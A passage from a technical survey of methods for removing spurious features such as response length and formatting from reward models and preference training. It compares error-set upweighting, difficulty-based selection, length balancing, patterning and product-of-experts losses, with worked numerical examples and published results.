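The method depends on the spurious feature being easier to learn than the intended one. Nam and colleagues tested this by swapping the two features' roles, using coloured images of handwritten digits in which colour and digit nearly always went together. A network trained to recognize the digit learned the colour instead, and got 50.3% on test images without the correlation, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on uncorrelated data. A network trained to recognize the colour got 99.97%, because it did not come to rely on the digit, which is harder to learn. Response length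 is easy to learn, so it meets the method's condition, but flattery may not, because recognizing it requires comparing the response with what the user said.

The proportion of bias-aligned examples in these experiments ranged from 95% to 99.5%. On the coloured digits, Learning from Failure raised accuracy from 77.6% to 85.4% when 95% of examples were bias-aligned, and from 35.3% to 63.4% when 99.5% were. Much of this gain depended on making the first network strongly biased. With 99% of examples bias-aligned, the full method reached 74.0%, but using the ordinary loss for the biased network gave 49.9%, no better than ERM. With the ordinary loss, that network had partly learned to recognize digits, so its errors did not reliably identify the exceptions.

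### Both methods with the Bradley-Terry loss

Both methods translate directly to preference pairs. Let mᵢ be the margin of pair i. For Just Train Twice, a first reward model trains for T steps, and its error set is

E = {i : mᵢ < 0},

the pairs in which it scores the rejected response higher. The second reward model then minimizes

−λ Σ_{i∈E} log σ(mᵢ) − Σ_{i∉E} log σ(mᵢ),

where the margins are now its own.

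For Learning from Failure, σ(m) takes the place of p. The biased reward model minimizes the average of (1 − σ(m_B)^q)/q, and the debiased one minimizes the average of −W log σ(m_D), with

W = log σ(m_B) / [log σ(m_B) + log σ(m_D)].

Suppose the debiased model still scores both responses in each pair equally, so m_D = 0. A pair that the biased model gets wrong with a margin of −2 then has a weight of 0.75, almost five times the weight of 0.15 for a pair it gets right with a margin of +2.

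The error set in Just Train Twice depends only on the sign of the margin, so rescaling the reward does not change it. The weight W in Learning from Failure does depend on scale, because a model with larger margins has more extreme losses. If one of the two reward models has systematically larger scores than the other, W partly measures that difference.

With DPO, a pair can be counted as an error when the chosen response has a lower implicit reward than the rejected one, or when the policy gives the chosen response a lower probability. The loss uses the implicit reward. Probability would be a poor basis for an error set because every extra token lowers a response's probability, so many of the "errors" would be pairs in which people chose the longer response. Upweighting those pairs would strengthen a length bias.

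A method that needs group labels only for the validation set offers little when the concern is length, because a developer can sort the training pairs by length just as easily. It is useful for flattery or misplaced confidence, where someone has to read each response to label it. In either case, the validation set's preference labels must reflect quality. If the annotators who supply them prefer longer responses, tuning will favour a reward model with the same preference.

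### When the error set contains mislabelled pairs

Upweighting errors assumes that the pairs a biased model gets wrong are useful exceptions, and label noise can break this assumption. Suppose the better response is longer in 60% of 10,000 pairs, and a random 25% of the labels are wrong, regardless of length. The longer response is then chosen in 5,500 pairs, of which 4,500 are labelled correctly and 1,000 incorrectly.

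A first model that always prefers the longer response gets the other 4,500 pairs wrong. All of these are bias-conflicting, so the premise holds in that sense, but the shorter response is better in only 3,000 of them. In the other 1,500, a third of the errors, the longer response is better and the label is wrong.

After upweighting, the pairs in which the longer response was chosen have a total weight of 5,500, and the others have 4,500λ. If λ is greater than 5,500/4,500 (about 1.22), the weighted majority favours the shorter response. A reward model that can detect only length will then prefer shorter responses, which are worse in 60% of the pairs.

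A reward model that can also judge quality is even more sensitive to upweighting. Giving λ times the weight to every pair in which the shorter response was chosen divides the odds in favour of the longer response by λ, so its best-fitting score advantage falls by log λ in every pair. The labels in this example were right 75% of the time in both groups, so they had no length bias, and ERM would neither reward nor penalise length. Any λ above 1 creates a penalty for length. At λ = 2, a response gains log 3 ≈ 1.10 for being better but loses log 2 ≈ 0.69 for being longer.

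Worst-group accuracy would not reveal this penalty while λ is below 3, because the better response still scores higher in every pair. A policy trained on the reward would nevertheless have an incentive to write shorter responses.

If annotators do favour length, the same subtraction can correct the bias. In the earlier example, annotators picked the correct response 90% of the time when it was longer and 60% when it was shorter. Setting λ to √6 ≈ 2.45 makes the two rates equal and removes the length weight entirely. But the longer response was chosen in 75% of those pairs, so giving the longer-chosen and shorter-chosen pairs equal total weight would require λ = 3, which is too high. The right value depends on how much the annotators like length for its own sake, which can't be determined from the pairs alone.

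Now suppose the first model is better at judging quality. It identifies the better response in 95% of the pairs where that response is longer and 80% of those where it is shorter. It disagrees with fewer labels than before, but most of the labels it disagrees with are wrong.

| Pairs in the error set | Length-only first model | Better first model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label, better response is shorter | 3,000 | 600 |
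| Correct label, better response is longer | 0 | 225 |
| Wrong label, better response is longer | 1,500 | 1,425 |
| Wrong label, better response is shorter | 0 | 800 |
| **Total** | **4,500** | **3,050** |
| **Share with a wrong label** | **33%** | **73%** |

Only 600 pairs, 20% of the error set, are the exceptions the method is meant to find. Two thirds of the set is still bias-conflicting, so checking only for that would make the set look better than it is. Doubling the weight of the error set would lower the weighted share of correct labels from 75% to 62% where the better response is longer, and to 67% where it is shorter. If λ is above 3.5, most of the weight in the first group is on wrong labels. These figures assume that the second model has no other way to tell which labels are wrong.

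Waterbirds has neither of these difficulties. Its labels are clean, and waterbirds on land make up just over 1% of the training images, so giving them much more weight corrects a severe shortage. If a quarter of the labels were wrong, the upweighted images could include about 1,200 mislabelled ones alongside the 56 waterbirds on land. In preference data, the spurious feature typically favours the wrong response in about 40% of pairs, so these pairs are already common and even a modest λ can give them too much weight.

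Learning from Failure has the same problem at first. Generalized cross-entropy comes from research on noisy labels, where it is used to keep a network from fitting mislabelled examples. The biased reward model will therefore leave many mislabelled pairs with a high loss, and these pairs will get more weight when the second model is trained. Nam and colleagues compare the slow learning of bias-conflicting examples with that of random labels, but a method that relies on slow learning cannot distinguish between the two.

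However, the relative weight gives some protection against wrong labels later in training. Suppose the biased model has a margin of −2 on a useful exception and the debiased model has learned to reach +2. The pair's weight is then 0.94. If both models have a margin of −2 because the label is wrong, the weight is only 0.50. This helps as long as the debiased model learns about quality before it memorizes the wrong labels. Just Train Twice lacks this protection because it fixes the error set before the second model starts training.

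The 25% noise rate is only an illustration. Singhal and colleagues trained standard reward models that had held-out accuracies of 61.5% on WebGPT, 70% on Stack and 80% on RLCD. Wrong labels could explain some of the errors, and differences in quality that the models failed to detect could explain others. Nobody can tell how much each contributes without independent quality labels.

### Confident errors in reward models

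The best evidence for the premise comes from the analysis by Singhal and colleagues described earlier, in which confident mistakes mostly favoured the longer response. They averaged each training pair's margin over several epochs, leaving out the first because it was noisy. They then binned the pairs by this average and calculated how often the chosen response was longer in each bin. This share rose steadily with the margin, from low among pairs the model confidently got wrong to high among those it confidently got right. The pattern was strongest on WebGPT, where PPO's gains also depended most on length.

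This suggests a change to Just Train Twice. Most margins were close to zero, so an error set defined by sign alone would include many pairs on which the model was almost undecided. A threshold, such as mᵢ < −1, would select the confident errors, which are more clearly related to length. But it would not remove the mislabelled pairs. If the longer response is better but is labelled as rejected, a model that follows length will also be confidently "wrong" about that pair. The analysis shows that confident errors are bias-conflicting, but not how many of them are correctly labelled.

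Singhal and colleagues also tried a method similar to upweighting. They retrained their reward models on the roughly half of the pairs in which the first model had low confidence, to test whether a set of easy pairs caused the bias. They measured the length correlation as before.

| Dataset | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, low-confidence pairs | Length correlation, all pairs | Length correlation, low-confidence pairs |
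|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 58.8% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Stack | 70.0% | 59.5% | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| RLCD | 80.0% | 77.2% | 0.67 | 0.57 |

The reward's correlation with length fell on all three datasets, but so did accuracy, by more than ten points on Stack. Some loss is expected because the test pairs have the same length imbalance as the training pairs, so relying on length improves test accuracy. The correlation on WebGPT was still 0.67, which means the reward was still biased toward length. When the researchers trained policies on the new rewards, a simulated judge preferred their responses to those of the standard PPO policies 44% of the time on WebGPT and Stack, and 50% on RLCD.

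Unlike Just Train Twice, the experiment discarded the easy pairs and selected pairs by low confidence, which covers many near-ties as well as errors. It shows that difficult pairs alone are not enough to train a good reward model, but upweighting with a moderate λ might still help.

### Dropping the hardest pairs

The opposite approach is to remove the pairs on which a first model has the highest loss. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Selective DPO. The method splits the training set in half, trains a DPO model on each half and uses each model to calculate the loss on the other half. It does this for three different splits, averages each pair's three losses and trains a new model on the pairs with the lowest averages, from easiest to hardest. Because no model scores pairs it has trained on, a difficult pair can't get a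 low loss through memorization. Just Train Twice could also score held-out pairs this way instead of stopping the first model early.

Difficulty was stable. Models learned the test pairs in much the same order across ten runs with different training subsets and across four language models. Gao and colleagues then trained models on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and evaluated them on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model as a judge to compare responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long responses.

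| Starting model | Method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Selective DPO | 28.9% | 27.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | Selective DPO | 25.3% | 24.9% |

The paper reports that dropping the hardest pairs raises the win rate by 9 to 16 percentage points. If dropping them helps this much, upweighting them looks like a mistake.

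Gao and colleagues argue that the difficult pairs hurt training because they exceed the model's capacity, not because their labels are wrong. In a smaller dataset, they flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs and trained from easiest to hardest, but the model's win rate still fell when training reached those pairs. On UltraFeedback, correcting labels with a separate reward model raised the win rate by less than one point. Larger models did benefit from more of the difficult pairs, and the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion.

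The flipping test is evidence against an error set like the one in the table above, where 73% of the labels are wrong and flipping them all would improve them greatly. It does not rule out a more even mixture, because if half of the difficult pairs were mislabelled, flipping them all would introduce as many errors as it corrected. The smaller dataset is also known for its high quality, so it probably has few wrong labels to find.

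A higher win rate also does not mean that a model relies less on a spurious feature. If difficult pairs are often ones in which people chose the shorter response, dropping them strengthens the preference for length, and a judge that favours long responses will rate the resulting model higher. The table is consistent with this, since adjusting for length raises the win rate of ordinary DPO but lowers that of Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses. Selective DPO still has a clear lead after the adjustment, so length cannot explain the whole gain, but the benchmark does not test cases where style and quality conflict.

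### Downweighting misranked pairs in DPO

*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a direct comparison. Let p = σ(m) be the probability that a DPO model gives to the correct preference. The gradient of the ordinary loss −log p with respect to the margin m has size 1 − p, so misranked pairs already have the most influence. FocalPO reduces that influence by multiplying the loss by p^γ, with γ = 0.05. Its gradient is largest for pairs with a margin near zero and shrinks for pairs the model gets badly wrong.

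With Llama-3-8B, this raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 47.5% to 49.8% and the length-controlled win rate from 48.2% to 54.7%. With Mistral-7B, the win rate rose from 18.6% to 20.1% and the length-controlled rate from 20.6% to 22.5%. The length-controlled rate rose more than the raw rate for both models, so longer responses are unlikely to explain the gains.

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse, multiplying the loss by 1 − p to emphasize misranked pairs. This did worse than ordinary DPO. It is the clearest result against upweighting errors, but the reverse version changes the weights much more than FocalPO does. FocalPO reduces the influence of a misranked pair at p = 0.1 relative to a correctly ranked pair at p = 0.9 by about 20%, while the reverse version increases it almost sixfold. The result shows that strong upweighting hurts, but a mild version might not.

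The weights in both versions also change throughout training as the model's margins change, whereas Just Train Twice fixes its error set in advance. *Just Train Twice* reports 77.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the set is updated every 10 epochs using the second network's errors, compared with 88.6% when it is updated every 50. So poor results from continuous reweighting do not necessarily apply to a fixed error set.

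One reason for downweighting misranked pairs is that DPO often fails to correct them. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often a policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested did so for fewer than 60% of pairs in common datasets. On one validation set, four models scored between 40% and 42%, or 53% to 54% after an adjustment for response length. They calculated that perfect optimization would typically have achieved more than 90%. DPO training rarely reversed a wrong ranking, even on the training pairs.

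This follows from the DPO loss. Let c be the rejected response's log-probability minus the chosen one's under the reference model. The policy ranks the two correctly only if the implicit reward margin m is greater than βc. If β = 0.1 and c = 50, perhaps because the rejected response is much shorter, the margin has to exceed 5. But at a margin of 3, the loss has already fallen by 93% from its starting value, and little gradient is left to increase the margin further.

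Multiplying such a pair's loss by λ would make the gradient larger, but most of the effect would still come before the ranking changes. This applies to DPO policies but not to separate reward models, which have no reference model to overcome. The ranking here is by which response is more probable, while the implicit reward can be correct as soon as m is above zero, so a pair can be ranked correctly by one measure and incorrectly by the other.

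### The missing direct test

No published experiment seems to have applied Just Train Twice or Learning from Failure to preference pairs and measured whether the resulting reward relies less on a spurious feature. Wang and colleagues' September 2026 survey of related work covers both reward-model debiasing and data reweighting but lists no method based on an error set.

Several reward models have used losses that emphasize difficult pairs, but for other purposes. *AdaJudge* (2026) multiplies the Bradley-Terry loss by (1 − p)^γ, which gives hard pairs more influence. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared a loss of this kind and several others with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which did best on RewardBench. That benchmark measures overall accuracy, so a loss that reduced the influence of style but was slightly less accurate elsewhere could still score lower.

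*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead reduces a pair's weight when the chosen response appears biased. This requires a score for the bias, so the method is closer to those that start from a known feature than to those that infer one from errors.

The results for Selective DPO and FocalPO do not settle the question, because win rate can rise while a bias grows.

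A direct test could use mathematics problems with checkable answers. Researchers could make the correct response longer in a chosen share of pairs, flip a chosen share of the labels and count how many pairs in the error set are useful exceptions. They could then train with several values of λ and measure accuracy separately on bias-aligned and bias-conflicting pairs to see how much label noise the method can tolerate. Accuracy alone might not reveal a length penalty like the one in the example above, so they would also have to compare the scores of equally correct responses of different lengths.

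## Reweighting pairs by a known feature or a measured effect

The weights in the previous section came from a model's errors, so wrong labels could distort them. Balancing and patterning do not depend on which pairs a model gets wrong. Balancing adjusts the data until a feature the developer has already named, such as length, no longer predicts which response people chose. Patterning estimates how each training pair affects the model's losses on a benchmark, then calculates weights that should shift those losses in a chosen direction.

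### Balancing pairs by length

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) matched the accuracy of the best specialized methods in image classification by subsampling or reweighting the data to even out classes and groups. Group labels mattered more for choosing between trained models than for training them.

With preference pairs, the simplest version keeps equal numbers of pairs in which people chose the longer and the shorter response. This ignores the size of the difference, so length still predicts the label if the chosen response is 200 tokens longer in one group and 20 tokens shorter in the other. Singhal and colleagues therefore sorted pairs by length difference into bins 10 tokens wide. They compared bins with opposite differences, such as 20 tokens longer and 20 tokens shorter, and discarded pairs at random from the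 larger bin until the two matched in size. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) describes a similar method for training a commercial model and notes that narrower bins reduce the bias more. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) combines length-balanced sampling with an explicit length penalty in the loss.

Singhal and colleagues compared reward models trained on the full and the balanced data.

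| Dataset | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, balanced | Length correlation, full data | Length correlation, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70.0% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80.0% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the length bias but left the model with little ability to predict preferences. It scored lower than always choosing the longer response, which would have scored 55.7%. Lost data is unlikely to be the main reason, because balancing a 55.7% to 44.3% split discards only about 11% of the pairs, or somewhat more with narrow bins. The model had probably learned little about quality to begin with.

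Results were better on Stack, where the balanced reward model's accuracy stayed well above chance. A policy trained with that model wrote responses averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 before reinforcement learning and 257 with the standard reward. In 57% of comparisons, a simulated judge preferred these shorter responses to the standard policy's, even though such judges may favour longer responses.

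On RLCD, the correlation barely changed, possibly because the reward model responds to something that accompanies length, such as detail, which balancing does not remove. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) predicts such failures when features are entangled or the data contain another confounder.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show where the losses occur. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports accuracy separately for pairs in which the chosen response is longer and pairs in which it is shorter. Singhal and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so some of the drop may be accuracy that the standard models gained by relying on length.

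### How balancing can create a length penalty

Balancing treats the whole association between length and the label as spurious. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, impartial annotators chose the longer response in 620 pairs and the shorter one in 380, and their choices did not give the reward a length bias. Balancing would still discard 240 of the 620 pairs to make the two groups equal.

| | Correct response chosen, before | After balancing |
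|---|---|---|
| Correct response is longer | 560 of 700 (80%) | 343 of 483 (71%) |
| Correct response is shorter | 240 of 300 (80%) | 240 of 277 (87%) |

The balanced data make annotators look biased against length. A logistic regression fitted to the balanced data gives a weight of 1.39 for correctness and log(380/620) ≈ −0.49 for length. Balancing also overcorrects in the earlier case of annotators who do like length, where it changes the fitted length weight from 0.90 to −0.20.

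This problem mostly doesn't arise in Waterbirds because the bird determines the label. A network that identifies the bird perfectly gains no accuracy from the background, whatever weights the training examples have. Preference labels are noisy, so even a reward model that always identifies the better response can fit them more closely by using length.

If the reward model cannot detect correctness at all, balancing does bring its length weight to zero. But the model can then only guess, because length was its only useful evidence (the longer response was correct in 70% of these pairs). *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) describes the same dilemma for language tasks in general, where too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in the data and too much discards meaningful signal.

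A developer who knew which responses were correct could avoid the penalty by instead keeping 300 pairs in which the correct response is longer and 300 in which it is shorter. Length would then no longer predict correctness, and annotators' accuracy would stay at 80% in both groups. However, preference datasets usually lack labels showing which response is correct.

### Deleting every pair with the feature

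An alternative to reweighting is to delete every pair that contains the feature. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, deleted the pairs containing bold text or lists, which made up 57% of their data. On responses that were identical except for formatting, the reward model's preference for bold text fell from 89.0% to 49.0% and its preference for lists from 92.5% to 52.5%, where 50% is neutral. But its accuracy on RewardBench also fell, from 98.3% to 92.2% on chat and from 83.1% to 75.5% on safety.

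Deletion also leaves a reward model easy to bias again. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues started from data without these formats and added pairs in which only the chosen response had bold text. Adding 0.7% raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88.0%, and the same share of list pairs raised the preference for lists from 51.0% to 77.5%. A few hundred pairs can determine the weight on a format when no other pairs constrain it. Balancing keeps pairs that push the weight in both directions, which should make the reward model harder to bias this way, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

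### Measuring the effect of each pair

Balancing requires a feature that someone can count. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) instead chose weights by estimating how each training example affects what a model learns. They worked with small models, and in one experiment two algorithms for classifying bracket sequences both fitted the training data perfectly. Reweighting the data changed how often training produced each algorithm. In *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026), Wang and colleagues applied the method to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, Gemma 2 9B, which they trained on 74,508 pairs from the Skywork preference dataset.

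The method begins with an ordinary trained reward model, whose weights are w\*. Wang and colleagues then sample 400 slightly different versions of it, with a probability density proportional to

exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²).

Here L is the average Bradley-Terry loss on the n training pairs. The first term favours versions that fit those pairs well, and β controls how strongly. The second term keeps the versions close to w\*. The sampling algorithm is gradient descent with added random noise.

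For each sampled version, the researchers record the loss ℓⱼ on every training pair j and the average loss φ on each part of a benchmark. The susceptibility of φ to pair j is

χⱼ(φ) = −Cov[φ, ℓⱼ − L],

where the covariance is taken across the sampled versions. It estimates how φ would change if training gave pair j slightly more weight. Extra weight on a pair favours versions with a low loss on it. If those versions also tend to have a low loss on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, where style favours the wrong answer, the susceptibility is negative and upweighting the pair should lower the Hard loss.

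### From a target to weights

The susceptibilities form a matrix χ with one row per benchmark loss and one column per training pair. Wang and colleagues used three rows, for the Easy, Normal and Hard losses. They then specified a target shift dμ = (2, −1, −2), which asks for a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard. Countless sets of weights could produce this shift to a first approximation. The pseudo-inverse χ† picks the one with the smallest sum of squared changes:

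ρⱼ = 1 + α(χ†dμ)ⱼ, where χ† = χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹.

The constant α sets the strength of the intervention. A made-up example with four pairs, two losses and a target of (2, −2) shows how the formula works.

| Pair | Effect on Easy loss | Effect on Hard loss | (χ†dμ)ⱼ | Weight at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | +1 | 1.5 |
| B | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| D | +1 | +1 | 0 | 1.0 |

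Pair C improves performance on both splits and D worsens it on both, yet their weights don't change because the target concerns the difference between Easy and Hard. Being useful in general therefore doesn't raise a pair's weight. In the real data, one large part of the Skywork dataset lowers most of the benchmark losses but helps Easy more than Hard, so its average weight fell. Pairs that other researchers had built to counter style bias received more weight than average.

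The theory covers only small changes, and the changes here were large. With α = 250, the formula gives target shifts of about 2 in the Easy and Hard losses, whereas a model that gives every response the same score has a loss of only 0.69. Wang and colleagues accept that the theory supplies a direction, and that the evidence that this direction is useful at this strength is empirical.

### Results on RM-Bench

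The researchers retrained Gemma 2 9B on the reweighted pairs with five random seeds. The table shows average accuracy before and after, in percent.

| Prompts | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1 → 92.8 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
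| Safety, should answer | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |
| **Overall** | **87.6 → 73.6** | **70.6 → 69.1** | **42.4 → 56.6** |

Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0. Normal accuracy, where style is equal, fell by 1.5, so the model relied less on style but became no better at spotting errors. On RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.0%.

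The overall figures don't show how much the results differ between domains. The bias in code didn't change. In chat, the gap between Easy and Hard disappeared, but both are now about eight points below Normal. Differences in style therefore still appear to affect the scores, sometimes favoring longer responses and sometimes shorter ones.

### The refusal pairs

The largest failure is on prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless and should be answered, not refused, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. Easy accuracy on these prompts fell by 44.1 points.

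Every training pair has its own weight, so Wang and colleagues could look for the cause. They found 2,112 pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. Other pairs with a similar length ratio averaged 0.56, so length accounts for roughly 60% of the reduction. Nearly all the refusal pairs came from a safety dataset that labelled their prompts harmless.

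The researchers then reset these weights to 1 and retrained. The fall in Easy accuracy on harmless prompts shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, while the overall gain on Hard was 14.6 points and the drop on RewardBench 2 stayed at 1.4. The pairs whose weights were reset made up under 3% of the data but had caused about two thirds of the fall in Easy accuracy on harmless prompts. An answer is longer than a refusal because it contains the help the user asked for, so length here was partly a sign of a core feature.

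A more detailed target, with separate losses for each of the five kinds of prompt, also prevented most of the damage. Easy accuracy on harmless prompts fell by only 1.7 points. The overall gain on Hard was smaller, at 10.2 points, and the drop on RewardBench 2 grew to 4.3 points.

### Pairs with reversed labels

The formula gave negative weights to 5.3% of pairs, or about 3,900. With a negative weight, the loss would fall without limit as the model ranked the chosen response further below the rejected one. Wang and colleagues instead swapped the two responses and used the weight's absolute value. The swapped loss also pushes the margin m down, but its gradient with respect to m is e^m times as large, which is about seven times as large at a margin of 2 and one seventh as large at a margin of −2.

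The method therefore trains the model on the opposite of some preferences, as well as changing how much each one counts. Some of those labels may have been wrong, but 27% of the 2,112 refusal pairs also had negative weights, and swapping them taught the model to prefer refusing harmless requests. With the more detailed target, the share of swapped pairs rose to 18.1%, which may help explain its larger drop on RewardBench 2. Setting negative weights to zero would show how much of the gain depends on swapping, but Wang and colleagues don't report that run.

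### The length-only control

The patterning weights correlate at −0.23 with the difference in word count between the chosen and rejected responses. To test whether length alone could explain the result, Wang and colleagues made weights that decrease linearly as the chosen response gets longer relative to the rejected one. Pairs whose difference was more than one standard deviation from the average kept a weight of 1. The table gives accuracy from single runs.

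| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 74.0 |
| Patterning | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 72.5 |
| Length only | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 64.6 |

The length-only weights replaced a preference for long responses with a preference for short ones, and they lowered the RewardBench 2 score six times as much as patterning's weights did. But the comparison is uneven because the researchers divided the slope by the correlation of 0.23, which made it more than four times as steep as a line whose weights vary as much as patterning's. Every pair whose length difference was between about 0.4 and 1 standard deviations above the average received a negative weight.

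The control therefore shows that a very strong length correction does harm. If its effects shrank in proportion to its strength, a version weak enough to match patterning's 12-point gain on Hard would lower Easy by about 17 points and RewardBench 2 by 4, compared with 14 and 1.5 for patterning. Patterning would still be better, but by much less, and the harms of a gentle correction might shrink faster than its benefits. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the length weight might give a better balance.

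### Transfer to other models

Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors, so it matters whether the same pair weights work for other models. Wang and colleagues trained three more models with the pair weights from Gemma 2 9B.

| Model | Change on Easy | Change on Hard | Change on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 | +16.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −16.0 | +13.6 | −2.2 |
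| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 | +2.8 | −0.6 |

The weights work for both smaller and larger Gemma models. The Llama model started with a similar bias, which hardly changed, and its gain on Hard is less than two standard errors from zero. The weights therefore don't describe a property of the pairs that affects every model alike. A developer using a different family would probably have to repeat the expensive step.

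### The benchmark as target and test

The same 1,327 RM-Bench prompts were used to define the target and to measure the result. The weights could therefore suit the particular way RM-Bench creates differences in style, in which a language model rewrites each response into plainer versions. Memorization of individual answers is not a concern, because the reward model never trained on those prompts and the three losses allow the weights to vary in only three directions.

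RewardBench 2 is a partial check. Its prompts and responses are independent of the target, but Wang and colleagues consulted its scores when choosing the target and α. It also measures general accuracy without isolating conflicts between style and quality, so a small loss on it does not show that the bias is gone outside RM-Bench. The more detailed target raised overall RM-Bench accuracy by 1.7 points but lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2, which is consistent with overfitting to RM-Bench. Wang and colleagues also did not train a policy on the new reward, and Lamparth and colleagues prove that one cannot verify that a correction has worked from scores on a fixed set of responses.

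Classification methods also use data that identify the bias, such as the group-labelled validation set in Just Train Twice, but they keep those data separate from the test set. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) uses such a set in a way that closely resembles patterning. It estimates how each training image affects the network's margin on each validation image, averages the effects within each group and gives more weight to groups with a high loss. It then deletes the training images whose overall effect is negative. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy on test images from 57.9% to 87.2%.

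D3M removes harmful examples but never reverses a label, and its objective does not include lowering performance on any group. Like D3M, Patterning could separate the data that sets its target from the data that tests the result, using half of the RM-Bench prompts to set the target and the other half to measure accuracy. Tuning a simple length weight on the first half would also make the control much fairer.

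RM-Bench also contains more information than a group-labelled validation set. Labelling groups in Waterbirds only requires recording each validation image's background, while RM-Bench needs responses known to be right or wrong, each rewritten in several styles. Wang and colleagues argue that patterning can target any bias a benchmark can measure, without anyone defining the feature in each training pair. To use it against flattery, a developer would first need a benchmark in which flattery and quality vary independently.

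## Training alongside a bias-only reward model

Product-of-experts training fits the main reward model together with a bias-only model, which is meant to absorb the spurious feature. It keeps the pairs as they are, whereas balancing and patterning change how much each pair counts. After training, developers discard the bias-only model and train the policy on the main one.

### Origins in natural language inference

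The method comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. Crowd workers who wrote contradictions for the training data often just added "not", so a classifier could do well by detecting negation. Classifiers also learned to predict that the premise implies the hypothesis whenever the two sentences shared most of their words. Three groups published closely related remedies in August and September 2019.

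Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, trained a bias-only model first, for instance a simple classifier that measures word overlap. They then froze it and trained the main model in combination with it. If b is the bias-only model's probability for a label and p the main model's, the combined prediction is

p̂ ∝ p × b,

rescaled so that the probabilities of all labels sum to 1. Geoffrey Hinton had introduced this combination, the product of experts, about two decades earlier. Multiplying is correct if the biased features and the rest of the input are independent of each other once the label is known, apart from a correction for how common each label is.

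*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) adds the two models' raw scores before converting them to probabilities, which gives the same result. It describes the main model as learning the residual, meaning whatever the biased model leaves unexplained. The main model learns nothing from an example if the biased model predicts its label with certainty, and learns as it would in ordinary training if the biased model gives every label the same probability.

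In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) trained the main model and the bias-only model at the same time. The bias-only model had its own loss, but the gradient of that loss did not update any layers the two models shared, so those layers did not learn the bias from it.

This training substantially improved the accuracy of BERT, a standard language model of the time. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raised it from 56.5% to 66.3% on a fact-checking test set where the claim doesn't help predict the label without its evidence. Clark and colleagues raised it from 62.4% to 67.9% on HANS, a test set in which every hypothesis reuses words from its premise, but lowered it by 1.3 points on ordinary test data. A simpler method, which weights each example by one minus the bias-only model's probability for its label, did slightly better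 on HANS, at 69.2%.

### The pairwise form

For a preference pair, let m_M be the main reward model's margin and m_B the bias-only model's. The two models give the annotator's choice probabilities of σ(m_M) and σ(m_B). Multiplying these and rescaling over the two possible choices gives

σ(m_M)σ(m_B) / [σ(m_M)σ(m_B) + σ(−m_M)σ(−m_B)] = σ(m_M + m_B).

The identity holds because σ(m)/σ(−m) = e^m, so multiplying the odds adds the margins. The loss is therefore

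L = −log σ(m_M + m_B),

which is the Bradley-Terry loss for the summed reward r_M + r_B. Training fits the sum, and deployment drops r_B. The correction for common labels disappears, because the first response is the chosen one half the time when pairs are in random order.

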